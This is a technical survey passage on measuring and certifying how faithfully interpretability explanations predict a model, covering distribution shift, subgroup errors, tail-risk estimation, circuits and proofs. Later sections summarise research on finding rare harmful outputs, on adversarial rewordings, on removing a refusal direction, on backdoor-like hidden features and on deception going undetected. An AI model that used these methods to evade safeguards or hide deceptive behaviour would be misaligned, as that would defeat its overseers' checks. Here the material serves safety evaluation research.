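The anchors were less than half as long with realistic images. David and colleagues suggest this is because the visible patches limit what the generator can draw. If a patch contains a curve found only in the digit 2, the generator will complete the picture as a 2, and the classifier will output 2. They acknowledge that this weakens the explanation, because the patch may only be correlated with the pixels that determine the output. With superimposed pictures, an anchor has to keep the output the same whatever surrounds it, whereas with a GAN it only has to do so in surroundings that normally go with it. The precision figures probably also refer to different distributions, so 0.993 is not simply an improvement on 0.982.

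The method also worked on a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The anchors it found covered the mouth or lower face, and all the examples shown had a precision of 1.0. But the distribution depends on the generator, and the method needs a good one for the classifier's data. David and colleagues could not get suitable samples for the large ImageNet collection. The distribution also depends on a threshold, which they chose partly by eye for the photographs because a lower one made the samples slower to produce and less varied.

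### Two populations from one data set

Even with real inputs, the choice of population can change which explainer looks best. Dasgupta and colleagues randomly split test records from the Adult data set into two populations. People with incomes of at most $50,000 had a 75% chance of being put in the first population, and everyone else had a 25% chance. They then compared four explainers on consistency, which is how often two people with the same explanation get the same output from the model.

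Anchors had the highest consistency in the first population, at 0.934, and SHAP had the highest in the second, at 0.885. The standard deviations over five repetitions were 0.003 and 0.006. These scores depend on the settings, which included a required precision of only 0.7 for anchors and rounding to one decimal place for SHAP values. Dasgupta and colleagues advise checking an explainer on the target distribution before deploying it.

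The scores are also hard to compare between populations. Given the data set's overall balance, about 90% of the first population and 51% of the second have low incomes. If the model's outputs are split in similar proportions, an explainer that gave everyone the same explanation would have a consistency of about 0.83 in the first population and 0.50 in the second. SHAP's 0.885 in the second population would then be further above this baseline than anchors' 0.934 in the first.

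### What carries over to a new distribution

Suppose a tester has shown that g disagrees with f on at most 1% of inputs from D, and people then use the model on inputs from another distribution, D′. Since f and g haven't changed, they still disagree on the same set of inputs, B, but the probability of B changes from p = D(B) to p′ = D′(B).

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any set of inputs. Since B is one such set,

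p′ ≤ p + TV

A second bound uses the density ratio w(x) = D′(x)/D(x), which is how many times as common an input is under D′. If the ratio is at most M for every input, then

p′ = Σ w(x) · D(x) ≤ M · p, summing over x in B

A disagreement rate of 1% under D can therefore become 20% under D′ at a ratio of 20, if the inputs on which g fails become 20 times as common. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% under D′, the tester would have to show a rate of at most 0.05% under D. That takes 5,990 inputs from D without a disagreement, compared with 299 from D′.

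Which bound is tighter depends on the kind of change. Between the two Adult populations, the total variation distance is at most about 0.39, and high earners are about 5.1 times as common in the second population as in the first. If a rule list has a disagreement rate of 1% in the first population, the total variation bound allows up to 40% in the second, while the density ratio bound allows up to 5.1%. But suppose all the reviews in D are in English and 5% of those in D′ are in Spanish, with no other change. The density ratio is infinite, but the total variation distance is only 0.05, so a 1% disagreement rate can rise only to about 6%.

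We can also combine the bounds. If inputs with a ratio above M make up at most a fraction a of D′, then p′ ≤ M · p + a. For example, if M = 2, a = 3% and p = 1%, then p′ is at most 5%.

A change in the distribution affects a single rule's precision only if it changes the relative frequencies of the inputs the rule covers. Suppose reviews containing "boring" become twice as common but are otherwise the same. The rule "if the review contains 'boring', f outputs negative" then has twice the coverage and the same precision.

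### Reweighting old results

A tester who knows the density ratio can weight each disagreement by w(x), as in importance sampling, to estimate p′ from results already collected under D. Estimating the rate in the second Adult population from records in the first means giving each high earner a weight of about 5.1 and each low earner about 0.57. Because the weights are uneven, 1,000 records from the first population give an estimate about as precise as 360 from the second would.

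Reweighting fails if D never produces some of the inputs in D′. For example, a sample of English reviews contains no Spanish ones to give extra weight to. It can also fail if D produces some inputs in D′ only very rarely. Suppose a kind of review has a probability of 1 in 100,000 under D and 10% under D′. A sample of 1,000 from D has a 99% chance of containing none, so the estimate will usually leave out a tenth of D′.

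In ordinary machine learning, reweighting avoids the need to label new data. This matters much less here, because f gives the correct answer for every new input. A tester with enough inputs from D′ to estimate the density ratio can usually run f and g on them instead. Reweighting is still useful if the explanation needs a human reader whose time is limited, or if f is no longer available.

The density ratio and the total variation distance are hard to estimate for text. Two collections of reviews may have no review in common, so directly comparing frequencies would give a distance of 1 even if both came from the same source. The tester can instead train a classifier to identify which collection a review came from. If it is right on 60% of a large, balanced set of new reviews, the distance is at least about 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. But the bound on p′ requires an upper limit on the distance, which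 the classifier doesn't provide, because a poor classifier may fail to tell the collections apart even when they differ. Even the true distance may be of little use. If nearly every review names a newly released film, reviews from two years have a distance close to 1, although g may work equally well on both.

Testing each kind of input separately is often more practical. Suppose a site receives reviews in English, Spanish and German. If the explanation and the model agree on 408 random reviews in each language, the tester has 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most 1% in all three. The rate on any mixture is a weighted average of the three rates, so the guarantee still holds if next year's reviews are mostly German, as long as the distribution of reviews within each language stays the same.

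### Simplified networks that fail on new inputs

Experiments are the best evidence about how explanations perform after the input distribution shifts, because worst-case bounds are loose and distances between distributions are hard to measure. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to close nested brackets. They then simplified one attention layer, which controls how much each earlier symbol affects the prediction. The simplified network makes its own predictions, so we can treat it as a surrogate and measure its fidelity to the original.

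One version of the simplified network kept only four dimensions of the vectors that the layer compares. These dimensions were chosen using 1,000 training sequences. On new sequences with familiar bracket structures, the simplified network made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often made different predictions. The simplified vectors seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and to lose finer detail that the original needed for new structures.

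A simplified network can also perform better than the original. When Friedman and colleagues made the layer use only the earlier symbol with the highest attention score, the simplified network matched the original on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone relying on it would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

Similar gaps appeared in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Agreement was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The largest drops came from simplifying one part of the network that appeared to copy words used earlier in the code. Agreement on repeated words was then 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. Deeper nesting within Java caused no visible drop, so not every shift lowers agreement. The models were small, and each experiment simplified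 only one component.

### Recent evidence from language models

Later work has found the same problem in larger models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. They used 32 versions of four simple tasks and three language models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Of 136 pairs of versions, there were 43 where each version's circuit worked on the other, 86 where only one circuit did and 7 where neither did.

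In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in a given box. A circuit found on questions about the first object listed scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The score measures how much of the model's preference for the correct answer the circuit reproduces. It can fall below 0 or exceed 1, so it isn't a fidelity, and bounds that assume scores between 0 and 1 don't apply directly.

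A circuit found only on addition problems scored −0.17 on the box task, and one found only on the box task scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mixture of the two scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. An analyst who expects several kinds of input should therefore include all of them when searching for an explanation, then test it on each kind separately.

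*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies sparse autoencoders and similar tools, which describe a network's internal activity as a combination of a few learned features. A shift in the inputs, such as a change of language, can move the activity into directions that these features don't represent well. The paper measures this mismatch with a distance Δ between the main directions of the features and those of the new activity, and proves that the extra activity lost because of the mismatch lies between two multiples of Δ². This distance is easier to estimate than total variation because it compares a limited number of directions instead of all possible texts. However, the theorem covers only how much activity the features can represent, so it doesn't bound how often an explanation predicts the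 wrong output.

Their repair rotates the features to fit the new activity and then refits them, without labels. They report that it did at least as well as full retraining in tests of whether the features have the expected effect on the model. The repaired features are a new explanation, so any fidelity guarantee for them needs fresh inputs from D′.

Failures outside the tested distribution are especially important in safety work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that finding no "deception circuit" in a simplified stand-in for a model is far from a useful guarantee that the model is safe. A stand-in tested only on ordinary text could match the model on that text and still miss deceptive behaviour that occurs only in unusual situations.

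The kind of input may also affect whether written explanations help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested language models' explanations of their own mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts. Five other language models had to predict how the explained model's behaviour would change if the prompt changed. The explanations didn't improve any of the five models' predictions. After the explained models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse. An earlier study by Mayne and colleagues had found that explanations helped predict classification decisions on tabular data. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that the difference in tasks may explain the different results, but the two studies could also differ in other ways.

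In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations tested only on the distribution that produced them can create an illusion of understanding. They recommend testing explanations on controlled shifts that preserve the proposed mechanism but remove shortcuts that would give the same answers. These tests are a good way to find out how far an explanation extends, but an explanation that fails them may still be reliable on D, and a guarantee limited to D remains correct.

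### What to record about the distribution

Naming the method is not enough for others to repeat a test. Someone who follows the original anchors paper replaces words with similar ones, while someone who runs the default code masks them. Both could report "95% precision for anchors" about different distributions. A report should therefore record:

- the source of the inputs, its dates and version, and any filtering, balancing or removal of duplicates
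- what counts as one draw, such as a review, a user or a whole document, and how the tester chose the sample
- for altered inputs, the originals, the chance of changing each part and the source of the replacements
- for generated inputs, the generator's version, prompt and settings, and the rule for discarding outputs
- the exact versions of f and g, including any settings that make f's outputs random
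- the software version and random seed

For the film-review classifier, the sampling entry might read: "299 reviews, drawn at random without replacement from the 48,210 English reviews submitted in September 2026, after removing exact duplicates and keeping one random review per user."

Another tester with the same seed and collection can reproduce the exact sample and check the count, but needs a new seed to produce independent evidence. The original tester should choose the seed only after freezing g, because an analyst who knows which inputs will be sampled can fit the explanation to them. If privacy rules prevent a company from publishing its logs, it can keep a fixed copy and let an outside auditor choose the seed and run the test on the company's premises.

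## Reading a fidelity bound: what it certifies on a fixed distribution

Suppose everyone who will use a test result agrees on the distribution D, and the tester made no mistakes. The tester ran the rewritten rules for the film-review classifier on 299 fresh reviews, found no disagreement and reported "99% fidelity at 95% confidence". In full, this means:

> The explanation g disagrees with the frozen model f with probability at most 1% on an input drawn from the fixed distribution D. The certification method approves an explanation whose disagreement rate is above 1% in at most 5% of random samples.

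More than 5% of published certificates can be false even when every test has valid 95% confidence. Suppose a company tests 1,000 explanations in this way, of which ten are perfect and 990 each disagree with f on 1.1% of reviews. All ten perfect ones pass, and so do about 36 of the others. These 36 certificates, out of about 46, are false. The practical harm is small, because these explanations exceed the limit by only 0.1 percentage points. An explanation that disagreed on 5% of reviews would have less than a one in four million chance of passing.

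### Groups that an average hides

A 1% disagreement rate can be spread evenly over all reviews, or it can consist of one kind of review that g always gets wrong. Let p be the overall disagreement rate, w the share of inputs that belong to some group, and p_G the disagreement rate inside that group. The group's disagreements are part of the total, so w · p_G ≤ p, and therefore

p_G ≤ p / w

If the overall error rate p is at most 1%, the error rate within a group is at most 2% when the group makes up half of all inputs and at most 10% when it makes up a tenth. For a group that makes up 1% of inputs, the limit is 100%, so an explanation could satisfy the certificate and still be wrong on every input in that group.

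Markov's inequality gives a limit on how common badly explained groups can be. Divide the inputs into groups that don't overlap, draw an input from D and note the disagreement rate of its group. The average of this number is p, so

Pr[ the group's rate is at least t ] ≤ p / t

If p is at most 1%, groups with a disagreement rate of 10% or more together contain at most 10% of all inputs, and groups with a rate of 50% or more contain at most 2%. This follows from the single bound on p, so it holds at the same confidence level for every way of dividing the inputs, including one proposed after the test. The bound doesn't identify which groups are badly explained.

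To certify a particular group, the tester needs fresh inputs from that group. Ruling out a 1% disagreement rate in each of ten groups, with 95% confidence in all ten results together, takes 528 clean inputs per group. For a hundred groups, it takes 757 per group, or 75,700 in total. If every combination of ten yes-or-no attributes counts as a group, there are 1,024 groups, which would need 988 clean inputs each, or more than a million in total.

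*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that LIME's local models matched black-box classifiers better for some protected groups than for others. On one of four data sets, fidelity differed significantly between all five groups, and on the other three it differed between the two groups compared. The differences in accuracy ranged from 0.3% to 20.6%. Gaps in AUROC, another measure, tended to be smaller when the black box was a logistic regression, possibly because LIME's linear formulas suit such a model better than a neural network.

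*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) summarizes such differences by the largest deviation of any group from the average fidelity and by the average difference between groups. Neither is a guarantee when the groups are small. If ten groups all have a true fidelity of 90% and the tester has 30 inputs from each, the worst group in the sample will typically be about 8 percentage points below the average. The average difference can also stay small when g fails completely on one group of many. Separate exact limits for each group avoid both problems, with the drawback given above.

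### Rare disagreements that matter

At a million queries a day, a 1% disagreement rate means 10,000 wrong predictions. Fidelity weights each one equally, whether the explanation missed a harmless quirk or a dangerous output.

The explanation "f never gives instructions for building a weapon" predicts the absence of such instructions for every input, so its disagreement rate is the probability that f gives them. Estimating how often f misbehaves in this way is therefore the same problem as measuring the explanation's fidelity. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a probability of one in a million, at a million queries a day, produces one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. Ruling out that rate by sampling takes about three million sampled inputs with no harmful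 output.

Searching for failures is much faster than waiting for them, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains that a search doesn't show how probable the failing inputs are. The paper adds that direct sampling preserves the probabilities but finds too few rare events to measure them, and that OpenAI's simulations of deployment have this problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) likewise warns that one input that triggers a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs.

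Importance sampling can combine the two. Angell and colleagues take a fixed prompt, alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common, and reweight the altered model's answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

The method requires access to the model's weights. It also assumes that the altered model can produce every answer the original can, and that a second language model judges harm correctly. If these assumptions hold, the estimate is right on average, but it isn't an upper limit. Angell and colleagues mix the altered model with the original at every token, giving the original a share α, which limits each token's weight to 1/α. The weight of a 100-token answer can still reach (1/α)¹⁰⁰, so the estimate can be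 far too low if the sample misses an answer with a large weight.

A related method multiplies several moderate probabilities. If one run in ten reaches a first warning level, and one in ten of those reaches the next, five such steps give a probability of 1 in 100,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies this idea to probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It notes that transforming a network's internal activity so that its components are uncorrelated doesn't make them independent. It reports that the resulting errors are mainly overestimates, which are safer than underestimates for someone who wants an upper limit.

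### Extrapolating beyond the sample

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from a small evaluation set to a much larger number of queries. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that a fraction 1/n of queries reach or exceed. Jones, Tong and colleagues assume that −ln(−ln Q(n)) increases linearly with ln n for large n, fit a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation set, and extend it to larger n.

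They tested this on attempts to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. It is useful for planning and did better than their baseline, which was too low 72% of the time, but it does not meet the standard for a 95% upper limit, which can be too low at most 5% of the time.

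The forecasts rest on four assumptions:

- evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution
- the straight line continues beyond the data
- the ten highest values represent the extreme queries well
- attackers don't adapt to the model's answers

The second assumption can fail without the sample showing it. If one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the behaviour, an evaluation set of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query.

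Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst risk among unseen queries, and their forecasts were accurate. However, the data consisted of 25 rewrites of each of 309 questions, which they split at random into an evaluation set and a deployment set. Unless they kept rewrites of the same question together, the evaluation set contained rewrites of nearly every question in the deployment set. A real deployment would include questions unlike any in the evaluation.

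### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Someone who wants the explanation to fail needs only one failure and can keep drawing inputs from D until they find it. If g disagrees with f on 1% of inputs from D, an adversary who compares the two on each draw has an even chance of finding a disagreement within 69 draws. The certificate remains true, because it limits only how common failures are.

Rewording a question can find failures faster than random draws. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had a probability of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. Among 25 ordinary rewrites, none designed as an attack, the highest probability was 0.28. An explanation that predicts a refusal would be almost always right on the original question but wrong more than a quarter of the time on that rewrite.

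### Comparing fidelity with a constant explanation

High fidelity is easy to reach when f nearly always gives the same output. If a fraud detector outputs "no fraud" on 95% of transactions, the explanation "f always outputs 'no fraud'" has 95% fidelity. Let b be the share of f's most common output. An explanation's improvement over the best constant is then

share of errors removed = (fidelity − b) / (1 − b)

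| Share of f's most common output | Errors removed by an explanation with 99% fidelity |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 95% | 80% |
| 99% | 0% |
| 99.5% | −100% (twice as many errors as the constant) |

Another common correction, Cohen's kappa, replaces b with the agreement expected from chance:

c = Σ Pr[ g(x) = y ] · Pr[ f(x) = y ], summing over the outputs y

The chance agreement c is how often g would agree with f if g guessed at random but kept the same output frequencies. When f and g both output "fraud" 5% of the time, c is 0.905, which is lower than the 0.95 fidelity of a constant explanation that always outputs "not fraud". An explanation with 97% fidelity then has a kappa of 0.68 but makes only 40% fewer errors than the constant. Kappa therefore makes the explanation look better, so a report should state which baseline it uses.

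With two possible outputs, a tester can check whether g beats the constant by looking only at the inputs where their predictions differ. If g predicts "fraud" on a share q of inputs and is right on a share π of those, then

fidelity(g) − b = q · (2π − 1)

If g predicts "fraud" on 3% of transactions and 90% of those predictions match the model, its fidelity is 2.4 percentage points higher than that of the constant explanation "not fraud". It beats the constant whenever π, the share of its "fraud" predictions that match the model, exceeds one half. Testing five fresh transactions that g labels "fraud" is enough to show this at 95% confidence if all five labels match the model's output, while 299 random transactions with no disagreement might not be enough.

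### When an explanation adds information

An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be useless. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) gives the example of an "explanation" that just repeats the model's output for a given input. It is always correct but adds nothing to what the user already knows.

One definition of informativeness is based on what an explanation rules out. Suppose a user knows that f belongs to some class of functions, such as decision trees, and has seen its output for one input x₀. Many functions in the class would give the same output there. The explanation is informative if the functions in this set that also fit the explanation have a lower Rademacher complexity than the whole set, meaning that they are less able to fit random noise.

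By this definition, the usefulness of an explanation depends on what the user knows about the model. The gradient of f at x₀ shows how the output responds to tiny changes in each feature. If the user knows that f is linear, the gradient and the output at x₀ determine f. If the user knows only that f is differentiable, the gradient is not informative, because f could have that gradient at x₀ and behave in any way elsewhere. Anchors are informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general.

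For example, an anchor with 99% precision allows exceptions with a total probability of 1% inside its region. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each point of any finite sample, give each box whatever output fits the noise, and still keep the anchor's precision at 99%.

This result is consistent with a precision guarantee. Rademacher complexity allows the choice of function to depend on the sampled points, so the exceptions can lie exactly at those points. In a fidelity test, f is fixed before the sample is drawn, so its exceptions don't depend on the sample. A user who draws a fresh input covered by the rule will still see the predicted output with 99% probability. The negative result matters more for a user who wants to know what f does at specific points, since the rule doesn't determine the output at any one of them.

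Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how robust or simple their model is, or provide explanations that hold throughout a region. They argue that explanations of single decisions by complex models would otherwise hardly satisfy the right to an explanation in the European Union's AI Act. The mathematics alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a legal explanation could be useful without reducing the Rademacher complexity of a function class.

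### Different mechanisms with the same outputs

Suppose two classifiers both output "positive" exactly when a review contains an even number of "not"s. One counts the "not"s and checks whether the total is even, while the other flips an internal switch each time it reads "not". The rule "positive if the number of 'not's is even" has 100% fidelity to both. The claim "the classifier keeps a count" is true only of the first, but no test of inputs and outputs can tell the two classifiers apart.

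He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a general account of which claims about mechanisms an experiment can establish. Let θ be the true mechanism and θ′ any mechanism for which the claim is false. The experimenter can carry out several kinds of trial, devoting a share wₐ of them to kind a. With Pₐ(θ) for the probability distribution of the results, the information distance is

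D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ wₐ · KL( Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′) )

KL is the same divergence that measures differences between next-word predictions. D* is the average evidence per trial against the false alternative that is hardest to rule out, if the experimenter divides the trials in the best way. (Strictly, the minimum is a limit that no single θ′ may reach.)

If D* is positive, any method that is sure to certify the true claim eventually, with an error probability of at most α, needs on average at least

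ln(1/α) / D*

trials. He and colleagues also prove that an experimenter who doesn't know the mechanism in advance can get close to this minimum as α becomes small.

Suppose g never disagrees with the model, and we want to show that its disagreement rate is below 1%. The hardest alternative to rule out is a rate of exactly 1%, and the divergence between rates of 0 and 1% is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01005. With α = 0.05, the formula gives a minimum of 2.996/0.01005 ≈ 298.1 trials. Rounded up, this matches the standard test's requirement of 299 inputs with no disagreements.

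If a false alternative gives the same results as the true mechanism in every available trial, the divergence is 0 and so is D*. Any method with error probability α then certifies the true claim with probability at most α, however many trials, such as input–output tests, it uses.

He and colleagues prove this for a pair of small networks. In one, four units repeatedly influence each other. In the other, each unit just passes a signal to the next. Whatever the starting state, each network's output matches the input set two steps earlier with probability about 0.578. But their "integrated information", a measure from a theory of consciousness of how much a system's parts depend on each other, is 0.28 bits in the first network and 0 in the second. Recording a single internal unit reaches odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

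The networks match only at that delay. Their outputs differ after one step or three, so a tester without internal access could tell them apart by reading the output at another time. But He and colleagues also prove that for every such recurrent network and any chosen delay, there is a one-way network with the same behaviour at that delay and no integrated information.

### When a hidden difference affects later behaviour

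*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) constructs two models whose outputs match only on the tested distribution D. One input feature is always 0 under D. The first model ignores this feature, while the second gives it a large weight. Every measure computed from inputs, labels and outputs under D is therefore the same for both models. If the feature becomes 1 in deployment, the second model's predictions can change.

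Shakhovska and colleagues describe this as an existence proof, not a claim about typical models, and compare the feature to a planted backdoor trigger. They conclude that certifying against such failures requires access to the model's structure, which is true if the tester can only sample from D. A tester who can choose the inputs and knows which feature to try can set it to 1 and watch the output change. Internal access helps most when there are too many possible triggers to test.

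### Certifying claims about circuits

He and colleagues applied their method to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Their claims were about attention heads, which move information between words. A typical claim was that some set of at most three heads carries the answer to a question at least 90% of the time.

To test this, they ran the model on two prompts with different correct answers and copied the chosen heads' outputs from the second run into the first. A trial succeeded if the model then preferred the second prompt's answer. They chose candidate sets of heads in a preliminary search, then recorded each claim and the resources they expected its test to need before starting the real trials, each of which used a newly drawn pair of prompts.

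They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials each, and 89% of these trial counts fell within the predicted ranges. All the certified sets also exceeded their thresholds in a separate validation sample. The success rate was high partly because they included only claims that the preliminary results already supported and ran only tests for which they had enough compute. The result shows that the method can establish such claims with a predictable number of trials, not that most claims about circuits are true.

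The usual practice of testing every candidate on the same batch of prompts was much less reliable. In experiments on six small GPT-2 models, He and colleagues set thresholds half a percentage point above the best candidate, so any claim that a candidate met the threshold was false. The usual practice accepted these false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their method accepted none in 3,600 audits.

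Three Qwen2.5 models recalled the capitals of countries with equal, almost perfect accuracy but used circuits of different sizes. At the 90% threshold, the smallest sufficient set had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in both the smaller and the larger one. Showing that no smaller set works requires ruling out every smaller set, and ruling out all pairs of heads in one model took between 100,000 and 300,000 trials.

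The guarantee for a certified circuit applies only to one kind of intervention, one threshold and one distribution of prompts. It shows that copying certain heads is enough to change the answer, but not what computation those heads perform.

### Certified stability

Anani and colleagues use "certified" in a different sense in their work on circuits. A circuit-search algorithm starts from a set of examples, such as photographs of crocodiles, and changing a few photographs may change the circuit it finds. Their method repeats the search after randomly deleting examples and keeps only the decisions about what belongs in the circuit that almost never change.

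The resulting theorem covers every data set that can be reached from the original by at most r insertions, deletions or replacements. With confidence 1 − α, a component certified as inside or outside the circuit keeps that status for all of them. The number of permitted changes is

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p_del), rounded down

where p_del is the probability of deleting each example and τ is the required consistency. For example, τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9 give r = 5.

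Stability doesn't imply fidelity. An algorithm that always returned the same ten neurons, whatever the examples, would be perfectly stable but could be wrong about every model. In the experiments, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than uncertified ones, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Stability is still useful, because a circuit that changes when someone replaces a few photographs probably describes those photographs rather than the model.

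### When predicting behaviour is enough

For many purposes, the mechanism doesn't matter. A cinema website can use the rule about "not" to predict how its classifier will label next month's reviews equally well whether the classifier counts or flips a switch. A regulator checking whether a bank's model follows a published lending rule mainly needs to know how often the model's decisions match the rule. A fidelity test measures how often they match, whereas a convincing account of the mechanism can still give wrong predictions.

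The mechanism matters to people who will change the model or want to know how easily others could change it. He and colleagues studied five models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. After they removed a single direction from each model's internal activity, the models refused at most 1.4%. Certifying that such a direction exists took 120 to 200 trials per model. Even an accurate count of refusals would not have shown how easy they were to remove.

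People also study mechanisms hoping to predict behaviour outside D. Those predictions need separate evidence, because the circuits that Rai and colleagues tested often failed on other versions of the same task.

### Proofs instead of samples

A mathematical proof can remove the 5% chance that an unlucky sample makes the bound wrong. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers. They developed 102 proof strategies and applied them to models trained from 151 random starting points.

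The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers, that means about 16.8 million sequences for K = 4 and about 10¹⁸ for K = 10. An account of how the model works can shorten the proof by covering many sequences at once. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general procedure, in which a verifier program takes the model's weights and the explanation and computes a bound on accuracy. The bound is certain to hold even if the explanation is poor, but it will then be weak or the proof will be long.

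This uses the explanation to prove something about the model. The resulting guarantee concerns how often f gives the correct answer, whereas a fidelity bound concerns how often g predicts f. The guarantee still provides evidence about the mechanism, since Gross and colleagues found that more faithful accounts gave tighter bounds and that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding.

The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated, and they had no pattern that an explanation could describe. A proof has to allow for the worst way these errors could combine, while in a random sample they may largely cancel out. The method also requires a precise mathematical description of D, which exists for random lists of numbers but not for the reviews that people will write next month. Sampling requires only a way to draw inputs, and the number of inputs it needs doesn't grow with K.

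A proof of 99% accuracy over D guarantees only an average. The remaining 1% of inputs could all belong to one group or be exactly the ones an adversary would choose. To rule out those cases, a proof must hold for every input, so the explanation must account for the model's behaviour everywhere.
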